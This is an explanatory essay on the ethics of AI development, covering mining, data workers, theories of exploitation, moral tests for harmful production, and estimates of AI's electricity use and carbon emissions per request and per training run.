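# Can AI Be Developed Ethically? The Evidence on Current Practice and What an Ethical Regime Would Require

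## How an AI system is built and who can be harmed along the way

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer systems that do work people once thought needed human intelligence, such as answering questions, writing programs or recognising what a photograph shows. Making one takes minerals, factories, electricity, water, a great deal of other people's writing and pictures, and many people's labour. The ethical question is whether anyone can obtain and use these inputs without damaging the environment, exploiting workers or wrongfully harming others, and whether an outsider could tell if they had.

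Audiences often ask Elisabeth Asser, a researcher who gives talks on AI, whether they can use it ethically. In the Norwegian article *Er det mulig å bruke KI på en etisk måte?* ("Is it possible to use AI in an ethical way?", Forskning.no, 2026), she answers that so far they can't, because of how developers make the models. She likens using ChatGPT or Claude to buying blood diamonds, a comparison she takes from the American researcher Joy Buolamwini. Morten Goodwin, who takes the other side in the article, calls this a drastic claim.

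The term "AI" covers very different technologies. The linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney criticise this looseness in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (2026). They argue that the usefulness of optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into text and long predates chatbots, is no defence of chatbots. The ethical dispute is mostly about large general-purpose models. A model, in this sense, is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer.

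### One model, from the mine to the answer

AI models run on specialised chips, which are made with mined metals. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) traces this hardware from mining to disposal. Miners dig the tantalum, tin and tungsten in dangerous conditions for low pay, and some of them are children. Chip plants then use large volumes of purified water and many hazardous chemicals, which puts their workers and people nearby at risk. Discarded hardware becomes electronic waste, and much of it goes to poorer countries, where careless dumping poisons soil and groundwater.

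The developer, the organisation that trains a model and decides to release it, needs a data centre, which is a building or campus full of these chips, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. The data centre shares a grid and a water supply with its neighbours. Where the electricity comes from fossil fuels, the emissions harm everyone through climate change, and people in poor countries most.

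Developers next collect text and images from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. Careful developers also record the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and on what terms. Authors and artists are harmed if developers use their work without permission or payment. So are the people whom the material depicts or describes, many of whom never published anything themselves.

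Much of this material is useless until a person has worked on it. In *‘End-to-end’ ethical artificial intelligence* (2024), Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, gives the example of a self-driving car. The car's cameras photograph the streets, but its software can't recognise pedestrians until it has seen a huge number of pictures in which people have marked them. Companies therefore split the job into tiny tasks and distribute them to many remote workers. Chatbots also need people to write sample answers, rate the model's attempts, and read violent or sexual material so that software can learn to block it. A data worker is anyone who does this labelling, writing, rating or screening for pay. Few data workers are employed directly by the developer. Most find tasks on online platforms or work for outsourcing firms, which employ them on behalf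 of developers and other clients. They risk poor pay, insecure work and, for those who screen the worst material, psychological harm.

Training is the computation that produces a model from data. To train a language model, the computer usually predicts the next piece of a text, measures the error, adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers generally train in rounds, starting with a long "pre-training" on the broad collection and then "fine-tuning" on smaller sets that data workers helped to make. All this computing harms the climate and people who live near the data centres.

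Then the developer releases the model as a service or as a file for others to download. From this point it can harm people who had no dealings with it, such as a woman whose face a stranger puts into a fake video, or a pensioner who loses savings to an AI-written scam. These people are third parties, meaning that the system's production or use affects them even though they neither sell anything to the developer nor use the system.

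Inference is running a finished model to answer a request or do a task. Every request uses power, so the burden on neighbours and the climate keeps growing with use after training ends. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, points out that an optimistic early forecast of AI's carbon emissions, by a team at Google, covered only training. She also finds human labour in inference. Workers check models' answers and, in some services, quietly step in when the software fails.

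In practice, these stages overlap and repeat, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and different companies often carry out different ones. This makes it hard to establish who is responsible. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the ordinary arrangements that let other industries find, isolate and correct a fault. Tubaro adds that outsourcing lets developers benefit from data work without having to manage the workers or set their wages. She also finds that minerals and labour follow similar routes across borders. Argentina supplies both to the United States, while Madagascar sends raw materials to Japan and South Korea and data work to France. Most of the damage occurs outside the leading AI countries that create the demand.

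People along the chain also have different relationships with the developer, so they can have different complaints. A data worker agreed to the job and was paid for it. If the arrangement wrongs her, the wrong is exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone and can happen even when that person agrees and benefits. A family living beside a data centre agreed to nothing, and its loss is an externality, a harm from production that falls on people other than the producer and its customers. Authors can be in either position. A novelist who licenses a book to a developer is a supplier, but one whose book is copied without permission is a third party because she has sold nothing, even though the developer uses her book as raw material.

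### How a system behaves and how it was made

Most published work on "AI ethics" is about how finished systems behave rather than how they are built. It asks, for example, whether a hiring program favours men or whether anyone can explain why a bank's software refused a loan. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) counted the themes in 84 sets of ethical principles from companies, governments, universities and others. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68, while sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in 6.

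Even 14 may be too high, since the count included any mention of the environment or energy. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 major guidelines and found that they tend to mention sustainability as something AI will help with. It checked separately for the hidden labour and resources that AI itself requires, such as labelling, content moderation and energy. Only the 2018 report of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, covered these. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the documents.

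He argues that these themes are popular because they have a technical fix. An engineer can write a program to measure bias in a model's output, but not one to raise a labeller's wages. This is plausible, though he also cites evidence that guidelines may have little effect. McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven ethical dilemmas from software work, and found no statistically significant difference between the answers of those who had seen a professional code of ethics and those who hadn't. If such codes change so little, leaving data workers out of them probably did those workers little direct harm, but the omission does show which problems the field was paying attention to.

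Both counts date from 2019, and the situation has changed somewhat since. In its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, cited in *Expert Assessment* (2025), UNESCO holds that nobody should use AI where it has disproportionate negative effects on the environment. For *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 135 countries up to September 2025 and found government policy frameworks on AI's environmental effects in 27% of them and on labour protection in 29%, against 58% for transparency. Of the environmental frameworks, 83% are not binding. The labour figure also covers protections for employees whose employers introduce AI, so presumably fewer countries protect the people who label data.

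Casilli's "end-to-end" proposal would extend AI ethics to the conditions in which people produce the data, tools and equipment. Ethics charters, he argues, assume that a voice assistant or a self-driving car raises ethical concerns only once consumers use it. By contrast, we judge shoe manufacturers by how they treat their workers and the environment, and don't call them ethical just because they sell to customers regardless of sex or address. Casilli also compares who writes the charters with who does the work. Jobin and colleagues found that no African or South American country had its own document in their collection, while most of the workers who do small data tasks for AI live in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

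The two kinds of ethics can conflict. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf observes in *Artificial Intelligence* that jobs meant to make AI ethically better may themselves be dangerous or exploitative. For example, a chatbot may decline to describe child abuse because someone spent months reading and labelling descriptions of it.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether AI can be ethical are usually asking whether current practice is ethical, whether ethical practice is possible, and whether anyone can check a company's claim that its practice is ethical. These questions require different evidence, and a firm answer to one settles less about the others than people tend to assume.

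Asser's comparison of AI to diamonds rests on objections to how certain stones reach the market. It leaves open whether miners could dig up diamonds under decent conditions, though buyers can't identify ethically mined stones by looking at them. Someone could accept the comparison entirely and still think ethical AI is achievable.

The software developer Tim Bray mixes the questions more instructively. In *Can AI Be Made Ethical?*, Bray (2026) asks about possibility and concludes that for now he sees no path. But he mostly condemns current practice, citing copying that he calls theft, energy use during a climate crisis, a business plan that consists of replacing workers, and badly paid data jobs. He is more divided about possibility than his conclusion suggests.

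Bray thinks the copying problem might be fixable. In music, the American organisations ASCAP and BMI collect money from radio stations and concert venues and pass it on to artists, and a similar system could pay authors whenever a model's answer draws on their work. This would require a model to produce a believable list of its sources, which Bray admits may not be technically possible. On energy, he had hoped that companies could share the cost of training one big open model, but then he read that inference uses most of the power, so sharing the training would address only the smaller part of the problem. No developer could solve the replacement of workers alone, and there he can only hope for a change in politics.

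The conduct of developers and their suppliers is also hard to check, and would be even if every developer meant well. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google all publish figures for their carbon emissions, but Arnez-Jordan and colleagues point out that this is voluntary and that each company decides for itself what to count. Further up the supply chain, chip makers keep some of the chemicals in their plants secret for commercial reasons, so even the people who work with them are unsure how dangerous they are. Independent research hasn't filled the gap. Adams and colleagues gathered more than 68,000 data points on governments, but their index does not directly assess the conduct of AI companies. At present, a developer with decent suppliers would have a hard time proving it, and a favorable company report doesn't rule out bad suppliers.

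### The main positions

Four views come up again and again.

- Ethical AI does not exist now. Asser and Bray both think so, and both leave room to change their minds.
- Reform can bring it about. Pope Leo XIV takes this view in the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), an encyclical that describes the miners and data workers behind each "seemingly immediate and flawless response". He asks for transparent supply chains and for due diligence, a company's duty to find, prevent and remedy harm in its own operations and those of its suppliers.
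- It cannot exist under present incentives, because competition punishes any developer that slows down or pays more. Hagendorff was already writing in 2019 that in business, skipping ethical considerations is the path of least resistance.
- The benefits justify the present costs. Bender and Muldowney often meet this as the claim that AI will bring health advice or education to people who lack them, and they answer that a real need doesn't prove that the product meets it or is worth its price.

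Some of these positions are compatible. Someone who thinks that no ethical AI exists today can side with the reformers or with those who blame the incentives, depending on what they expect from governments and markets. The defence from benefits is different, because a defender of AI can grant every harm along the chain and still hold that none of it is wrong. When a delegate at a summit in New Delhi challenged Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about the energy that AI uses, he replied that "it takes a lot of energy to train a human" too, counting twenty years of life and food. Banerjee and Hamza (2026), who report the exchange in *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines*, object that this measures a person and a rack of computers by the same standard of efficiency. Altman's reply doesn't deny the energy use, and better figures on emissions or wages won't settle a disagreement about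 whether the harms are wrong.

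## Moral tests for a production process that causes harm

Anyone who calls a harm wrong relies on some rule about when a producer may cause harm, even if they have never stated it. Most of the arguments about AI use four such rules, which are easier to compare in a simpler case.

An imaginary coal-fired power plant is worth $10 million a year to its owner and customers, after running costs. Its soot does $2 million of damage a year to a hundred households downwind, mostly through illness and spoiled crops. A filter costing $3 million a year would stop the soot, though a little dust would still escape.

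### Four tests on one power plant

Under the no-harm test, a producer may not harm anyone. The plant must close even with the filter, because of the dust. A wind farm whose hum keeps one neighbour awake must also close, as must nearly every factory, farm and railway. Few people accept this. Cars predictably emit greenhouse gases, as van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but that alone doesn't make all driving wrong.

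In *Against Vibes Part 2*, the computer scientist William Bowman defends a more careful version. He argues that harm always outweighs pleasure and that nobody can weigh one harm against another. But he counts only consequences that a person could reasonably foresee, and his rule applies only when someone has a harmless option. If closing the plant would cut off a hospital, every option harms somebody, so Bowman's rule doesn't make any of them unethical. Large industrial decisions are nearly always like this. The rule seemed to forbid almost everything, but it therefore allows most of it, including running the plant without the filter.

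The compensation test allows harm if the producer fully makes up for it. Under this test, the owner can pay the households $2 million a year instead of buying the filter, because paying is cheaper. The test is attractive because it makes the soot cost the owner as much as it costs the neighbours. The main objections are that money can't make up for some harms, such as a child's death, and that nobody asked the households whether they wanted the deal. The owner also has to find everyone affected, which is manageable for a hundred households downwind but not for the people whom the plant's carbon dioxide will harm, since some of them aren't born yet.

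Under the rights test, nobody may impose certain harms on others without their consent, however large the benefit or the payment. Producers may still cause ordinary nuisances. Suppose illness counts as a prohibited harm and dusty windowsills count as a nuisance. The owner must then buy the filter, even though it costs more than the damage it prevents, unless every household agrees to live with the soot. The line between prohibited harms and nuisances is hard to draw. If even dust counts as a violation, any one household can shut the plant, and the rights test becomes the no-harm test. Consent is also hard to rely on, because a family that can't afford to move may agree to almost anything.

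The fair-benefit test allows harm if the benefits are larger and fairly distributed. The plant easily meets the first condition. If only the total mattered, the owner should skip the filter, because the net gain is $8 million a year without it and $7 million with it. The plant fails the second condition if the downwind households are poor and the electricity goes to a rich suburb, but it might pass if those households got cheap power. The main objection is that this test, unlike the compensation test, can leave some people worse off for the sake of others without their agreement. Another is that asthma and cheap electricity have no common unit, and the person who weighs them is often the person who profits. A defence of AI that only lists its benefits does not address whether they are fairly distributed.

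### Exploitation when both sides gain

All four tests were easiest to apply to the neighbours, who never dealt with the plant. Now suppose the owner hires a woman to clear the ash. Her work is worth $10 an hour to him. Elsewhere she could earn $2 an hour, barely enough to live on. She agrees to do the job for $3 an hour, which leaves her better off.

If harm means leaving someone worse off than she would otherwise have been, the owner hasn't harmed her, and even the no-harm test allows him to continue. But she may still be worse off than she would have been under a fair deal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains. Theories of exploitation are attempts to define the fair deal, or to explain what is wrong with the arrangement apart from its price.

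He keeps $7 of the $8 an hour of gain they create together, but that uneven split may not explain what is wrong with the arrangement. In the encyclopedia's example, a passer-by sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, 99.9% of the gain goes to the hiker, so judging by the split would make the passer-by the victim.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in 1996 that we should instead compare the price with the one a competitive market would produce if neither side could exploit the other's ignorance or desperation. Water would be cheap in such a market, so charging $1,000 for it is exploitative. The ash cleaner's wage is exploitative if several informed employers competing for her would have paid more. Wertheimer said that the competitive price "may or may not be a 'just price'" and claimed only that it may well not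 be exploitative.

His test is weakest where labour is plentiful, because even a competitive market might pay $3 if thousands of people need the job. Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* reports that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds the criterion conservative. Her own view, which is closer to the idea of a living wage, is that it is unfair to profit from people without ensuring that their basic needs are met. This fits the ash cleaner's case well but works badly as a general theory, since two very poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's needs, and one millionaire can cheat another over a yacht.

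Nicholas Vrousalis argues in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013) that the wrong of exploitation lies in the use of power and can occur even at a fair price. He defines economic exploitation as using someone's economic vulnerability, within a systematic relationship, to take the fruits of their labour. The owner has power over the cleaner because he has the plant and she has nothing comparable. On Vrousalis's account, when the owner uses that power to enrich himself, he treats her disrespectfully, and this makes it a form of domination.

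Vrousalis's best-known case uses the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. When winter comes, Ant has three options. He can do nothing, which leaves him with 10 and Grasshopper with 1. He can shelter Grasshopper in return for a sweatshop contract, which leaves them with 12 and 2. Or he can shelter Grasshopper for free without losing anything himself, which leaves them with 10 and 3. Grasshopper sang all summer, so his plight is his own fault and no earlier injustice explains what is wrong with the contract. Still, if Ant helps at all, he mustn't do it through the contract.

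Richard Arneson objects that using someone's need is harmless unless the terms are also unfair. A sandwich seller, for example, profits from hungry customers without wronging them. Vrousalis (2016) replies that this makes exploitation nothing more than unfairness. Ordinary usage may combine the two views. According to Ferguson's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, people across the political spectrum understand exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes.

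The domination account is of limited use for comparing companies. Vrousalis thinks ending class domination would require abolishing capitalist ownership, so a developer fails this test whether its suppliers are decent or terrible. But the account is useful for identifying evidence that wage figures leave out, such as whether workers can complain or refuse a task without losing their livelihood.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young started with the conditions in which such a bargain is made. She argued that structural injustice arises when many people and institutions, mostly following accepted rules, together leave some groups open to domination or deprivation while widening the opportunities of others. The ash cleaner may have few options because her school was bad and the plant is the only employer in town. The owner caused none of this and may pay the same wages as plants elsewhere.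 In *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal*, Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel (2023) draw on Young to argue that an ethical assessment of AI can't look only at what developers and users do and treat the background conditions as normal.

However, someone can profit from an injustice without exploiting its victim. Matt Zwolinski, the best-known philosophical defender of sweatshops, gives the example of a builder who charges the usual price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder has done nothing wrong. The example suggests that a structural injustice can be real and serious without showing what any one employer has done wrong. According to the encyclopedia, Benjamin Ferguson proposes that people exploit others only if they believe, or are negligent in failing to believe, that their gains wrong the other party. On that view, a developer can't excuse itself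 by never asking what its outsourcing firm pays.

### The non-worseness argument

The plant's owner has a reply to all of these theories, and it is a good one.

1. He has no duty to hire the woman, so turning her away is permissible.
2. Hiring her at $3 an hour leaves her better off than turning her away. She consents, and nobody else loses.
3. An arrangement that is better for someone and worse for no one can't be morally worse than a permissible alternative.
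4. So hiring her at $3 an hour can't be seriously wrong.

Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim. Wertheimer wrote the classic version as the words of an imaginary defendant, but he rejected the claim himself, as *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) points out.

Zwolinski applied it to sweatshops. He argued in 2007 that most of us do nothing for poor workers abroad, while a factory owner at least offers them something they are eager to accept, so critics have to explain why a small benefit is worse than none. He also concluded that consumers and governments have strong reason not to do anything likely to put these workers out of work. In 2012 he and the economist Benjamin Powell added that a worker can waive whatever extra duties an employer acquires by hiring her. They also argued that the bargains are less lopsided than they look. A worker may get $1 for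 making a shoe that sells for $100, but most of the other $99 pays for materials, transport, advertising and the shop's markup.

Some critics dispute the second step. Denis Arnold and Norman Bowie argue that low pay is only one symptom of a failure to respect workers, alongside violations of labour law, physical danger and coercion. A job that injures people may not leave them better off, and a threatened worker hasn't consented. For data workers who screen violent material, the wage has to be weighed against any psychological injury.

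Faraci's reply is stronger because it works even if the job really is beneficial and freely chosen. The owner and the cleaner produce something together, and the owner keeps too much of it. The third step wrongly treats him as a benefactor who has given a little and now faces a demand for more. It would be odd if giving to charity were optional but anyone who gave a cent had to give a tenth of their income. The owner, however, isn't giving anything away. Fairness can govern how two people split the gains from dealing with each other, even though it doesn't apply to people who never deal with each other.

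Faraci treats the waiver similarly. If I owe you $100 and offer $50, you might accept because you can't get the rest, but I still owe you $50. The analogy assumes that the employer owes a fair wage, which Zwolinski disputes, but it does show that accepting an offer is weak evidence of having given up a claim. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* takes the opposite view of consent, arguing that if the consent is morally valid, and valid consent changes what others may do, then many textbook cases of exploitation aren't wrong.

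One can also accept the third step and conclude instead that neglect is perhaps worse than we thought. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians recalls the economist Joan Robinson's remark that being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared with "the misery of not being exploited at all". If so, a rich company that sends no work to poor countries has less reason to be proud.

Zwolinski's argument still holds, but only as a warning to outsiders. The owner can hire fairly, hire unfairly or not hire. Outsiders often can't make him pay more and can only drive him out of business, so they have to choose between an unfair job for the workers and no job. Faraci concludes that one can consistently hold that the owner acts wrongly and that nobody should stop him. The warning assumes that pressure to raise wages destroys jobs, which many critics of sweatshops deny. The encyclopedia notes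 that a ban on exploitative terms can work where the stronger party has market power and can afford to offer better terms, but not in a highly competitive market, where it can't. The dispute over data workers' pay therefore depends a good deal on how much more developers and outsourcing firms can afford to pay.

### When environmental harm is permissible

The non-worseness argument applies only to deals that the parties agree to and that leave no outsider worse off, so it cannot justify pollution, or a developer copying a novel without permission. For environmental harm, van Uffelen and colleagues propose seven conditions that the development of an AI system should meet.

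Three of the tests concern who gains and who loses. The benefits must outweigh the environmental impact, the system must do as much as possible for the people who are worst off, and it mustn't push anyone below a minimum level of well-being. Two concern how the decision is made. Everyone affected must have a say, through a representative if necessary, and those hit hardest must have real influence. The last two concern respect. The people deciding, and the system itself, must treat everyone affected as full members of society, and must support people's confidence and self-respect instead of damaging them. The paper extends most of this to future generations, animals and ecosystems.

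The conditions combine two of the tests from the power plant example. Weighing benefits and attending to the worst off belong to the fair-benefit test, while the minimum level of well-being is a limit like those in the rights test. The paper's example of a smart grid, software that balances electricity supply and demand, shows why a net benefit isn't enough. Belgium and the Netherlands get a steadier supply, but the climate harm from running the software falls largely on poorer countries that did little to cause climate change.

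van Uffelen and colleagues answer three objections. Clean electricity wouldn't solve the problem, they argue, because hardware, water and waste remain, and a data centre that buys up a wind farm's output may leave its neighbours with dirtier power. Nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular model, but rough estimates of who gains and who suffers are good enough for deciding whether to build. To the charge of vagueness they largely plead guilty, and call the conditions a starting point for discussion.

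The conditions about benefits are vague, and one of them is also very demanding. Read literally, the condition about the worst off would rule out a good cancer-detection system for Belgian hospitals if the same effort could do more for farmers in Chad. It's also unclear what to assess when a system has many uses. A smart grid has one purpose, so it is at least possible to list its benefits. But people use a general-purpose model for cancer research, homework and spam, and no single judgement about its benefits will fit every use. The conditions about voice are easier to check, because there is usually a record of whether a company consulted the people near a planned site and changed anything as a result.

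Heilinger and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake of approving AI systems too easily. A system can be sustainable in how it is made or in what it is used for, and each has an environmental and a social side, which gives four things to check. A system that does well on only some of them has "thin" sustainability. They would reserve the word "sustainable" for systems with "thick" sustainability, which requires all four, or as many as apply. A model that runs on wind power would not qualify if the workers behind it were badly treated or if its purpose is to sell more oil.

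The paper answers the objection that any improvement is welcome by arguing that calling a partial improvement "sustainable" misleads people and helps companies whose practice is harmful. The paper is right about the word, but this doesn't show that the improvement is worthless. The filter on the power plant is worth having even if the ash cleaner's wage stays at $3. An all-or-nothing label also gives a company little reason to fix one problem before it can fix the rest, so it's better to report the four results separately.

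Heilinger and colleagues also warn about growth. When a process becomes more efficient, it becomes cheaper, so people use more of it, and this rebound effect can cancel some or all of the saving. They think that in an economy committed to permanent growth, even "thick" sustainable AI would probably be self-defeating, because the growing number of systems would use up the gains. Whether this has happened with AI's electricity use is an empirical question.

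### What buyers and users owe

Most people who ask whether they can use AI ethically will never train a model or hire a data worker. They're more like the power plant's customers, who only switch on a lamp.

Even one customer adds to the plant's expected soot. Suppose the plant fires up another boiler for every thousand customers it gains. A new customer has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering it, so on average joining adds a thousandth of a boiler's soot. That harm is small, but so is the benefit of one lamp. The reasoning fails only if supply doesn't respond to demand at all.

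Bowman thinks this is AI's situation. He argues that investors and lenders pay for the industry's expansion and that many subscriptions lose money, so using a model or even subscribing to one gives the industry no power. In his view, the industry would be as powerful as it is now even if everyone boycotted it. This is hard to believe, because investors put in money expecting customers and would soon stop if nobody used the products. Bowman himself says the point is debatable and largely refuses to pay anyway. He is more convincing on the other ways people strengthen the industry, such as repeating its claims uncritically or bringing its products into a workplace, since a manager who signs up a whole university does far more than a student with one account.

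A case from Vrousalis suggests that people can share in a wrong that none of them could have done alone. Three weak thugs surround a man. None could overpower him alone, but together they could, so he hands his money to the first, who runs off without sharing it. The first thug dominates the man with power he has only because the other two are there. Unlike the thugs, most customers intend no harm, and many don't know of any. But customers who do know can't excuse themselves by saying their part was too small to matter, just as the thugs can't.

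What a buyer should do also depends on who is harmed. Buying less from a polluting plant is sensible because it slightly reduces the soot, as the neighbours want. But if customers leave because of the ash cleaner's low wage, she may lose her job, so it's usually better to stay and press for higher wages, unless the workers themselves ask for a boycott.

Young's account of responsibility, developed with the anti-sweatshop movement in mind, fits well here. It separates blame for a past wrong from a shared duty to change the arrangements that keep producing such wrongs. Everyone who takes part has some of that duty, and people with more power have more. A government department buying thousands of licences can make wages and emissions a condition of the contract. A subscriber can ask questions, support the workers' organisations and avoid wasteful use. It would be unreasonable to demand much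 more, particularly of someone whose employer requires the software.

### The tests in short

- No harm: does the process leave anyone worse off, and did the producer have a harmless alternative?
- Compensation: has the producer found everyone it harmed and paid them in full, and can money make up for the harm?
- Rights and consent: does the harm cross a line that no payment justifies without agreement, and could the people who agreed, including workers, have refused?
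- Fair benefit: are the benefits larger than the harms, who gets them, and do workers receive a fair share of what they help to produce?

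## Electricity and carbon emissions

All four tests require an estimate of the harm. For the climate, that means estimating how much electricity AI uses and how much greenhouse gas is emitted in generating that electricity. The arithmetic is easy, but developers publish few of the measurements it requires.

Most published figures cover only operational emissions, the greenhouse gases from generating the electricity that computers and their buildings use. Embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware and buildings, are harder to estimate. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites a 2021 review that put them at about 30% of digital technology's total emissions. Nobody can fully calculate the embodied emissions of AI chips, because the manufacturer TSMC doesn't release detailed data on its processes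 or suppliers (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, 2025).

### From a chip to a gram of carbon dioxide

A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant. They work for Google, and theirs is the most complete measurement that any large developer has published. The median text request, the one in the middle when all requests are ranked by energy, used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The total builds up in stages:

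1. The AI chips use 0.14 Wh while they work on the request.
2. The rest of the server, mostly its ordinary processor and memory, uses about 0.06 Wh.
3. Google keeps spare machines switched on for busy periods and breakdowns. Each request's share of their power is about 0.02 Wh, which brings the total to 0.22 Wh.
4. The building needs power for cooling and other overhead. Engineers express this as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole data centre divided by the energy used by its computers. Google's average is 1.09, and 0.22 × 1.09 is 0.24 Wh.

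Emissions equal the energy used multiplied by the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the greenhouse gas released per unit generated. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) lists national averages of 0.041 grams per watt-hour for France, 0.384 for the United States and 0.671 for India. The same answer therefore causes about 0.01 grams of emissions on the French grid, 0.09 on the American one and 0.16 on the Indian one. The location of a developer's data centres can affect emissions more than the quality of its chip design.

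Google's count leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device. Researchers usually estimate the emissions from training by multiplying the chips' total running hours by the power of each chip, the PUE and the carbon intensity of the electricity.

### One training run with two totals

Meta released its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024 with a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and how it was made. The card, reproduced in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, is still useful despite the models' age because it gives two emissions totals for the same training. Training the largest model took 30.84 million chip-hours on chips with a maximum power of 700 watts, or about 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a million kilowatt-hours) at full power. One of Meta's totals for that model is 8,930 tonnes, which works out at 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, close to the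 American average.

Meta's total of 8,930 tonnes comes from location-based accounting, which uses the actual mix of power stations on the local grid. Its other total, zero, comes from market-based accounting, which uses the clean-power contracts and certificates that a company has bought. Meta reasons that the training caused no emissions by this second method because the company has matched all its electricity use with renewable energy since 2020. Meta also reported two totals for Llama 4, 1,999 tonnes location-based and zero market-based, according to ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*.

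The market-based total has some merit, because a company that pays for new wind farms deserves some credit for them. A long-term contract gives the builder of a wind farm a guaranteed customer, which makes the project less risky and easier to finance. Luccioni and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google signed almost 30% of all such corporate contracts in 2020. Other customers on the grid also get some of the clean power.

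But a contract to buy wind power doesn't change which power stations are running on a windless night. And if the wind farm would have been built anyway, the contract only assigns its clean power to one customer on paper. Luccioni and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which the real emissions from big technology companies' data centres could exceed reported emissions by more than 600%. The location-based total is the better starting point for judging harm, with a deduction for clean power that the company can show it added.

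Even the figure of 8,930 tonnes is uncertain. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a question on the model's public page, a user called mrchrisadams asked how Meta had calculated its figures. The paper Meta linked to as its method seemed to be about Google. For the earlier Llama 2, Meta had multiplied chip-hours by the chips' maximum power and left out cooling, the rest of the servers and the network between them. If Meta used the same method again, the total leaves out those emissions, but it also overstates the chips' own electricity use, because they seldom draw their maximum power.

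Google's carbon figures for Gemini are market-based too. Elsworth and colleagues report that emissions per median request fell 44-fold in a year while energy use fell 33-fold, and they credit both clean-power purchases and better software. The energy figure is safer to compare with other companies' figures.

### Why estimates for one answer differ a hundredfold

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 estimates, drawn from 13 sources, of the energy AI uses for a single task. Its 33 estimates for a short chatbot answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh.

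One reason is the measurement boundary, meaning what a figure includes. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only busy chips in Google's most efficient data centres, their result fell from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh. Bahi therefore records whether each estimate includes the chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, building overhead and hardware manufacturing. To convert the estimates to a common boundary of server plus building, he multiplies chips-only figures by 1.72, a ratio taken from Google's measurements, and server-only figures by 1.13. He leaves the other estimates unchanged. He then takes the median of the comparable estimates for each kind of task.

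Bahi attributes most of the disagreement to boundaries and to differences between tasks. But his hundredfold range is for a single kind of task and remains after he adjusts the boundaries, which suggests that other factors contribute. The lowest estimate is for a small open model, and the highest is a 2023 calculation that relied on early guesses about ChatGPT's hardware. Test conditions also matter, because commercial services process many requests together on the same chips, while some benchmarks process one at a time and so probably overstate the energy per answer. Elsworth and colleagues found two benchmarks that differed sixfold on the same Llama model.

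The estimates agree much more closely when they describe similar services. The five that cover the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a generic service of that size, range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. The often-repeated figure of 3 Wh per ChatGPT request is probably about ten times too high for a short answer today.

Across different tasks, the gaps are far larger. A "reasoning" model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a whole job, such as fixing a fault in some software, and it may call the model dozens of times and reread a growing pile of text each time. These are Bahi's values:

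| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 |
| One job for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |

The lower rows should be read with caution. Bahi built the database alone and checked every entry himself. Of the 134 estimates, 98 come from models of how the hardware probably behaves and only 22 from direct measurement. A single modelling study supplies 91 of the entries, including nine of the ten behind the reasoning value.

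The agent value comes from one analyst, Zeke Hausfather, who worked from logs of his own use. An agent uses much of its energy rereading text that the system has already processed and stored, and no provider discloses how much energy this takes. Hausfather tried assumed values from 1% to 25% of the energy needed for new text, which accounts for most of the range in the table. A coding job clearly takes far more energy than a chatbot answer, but whether it takes 200 or 800 times as much is unknown.

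### From one answer to a billion users

Bahi gives a rule for scaling these figures up. If a billion people each use E watt-hours a day, the average power needed is E/24 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

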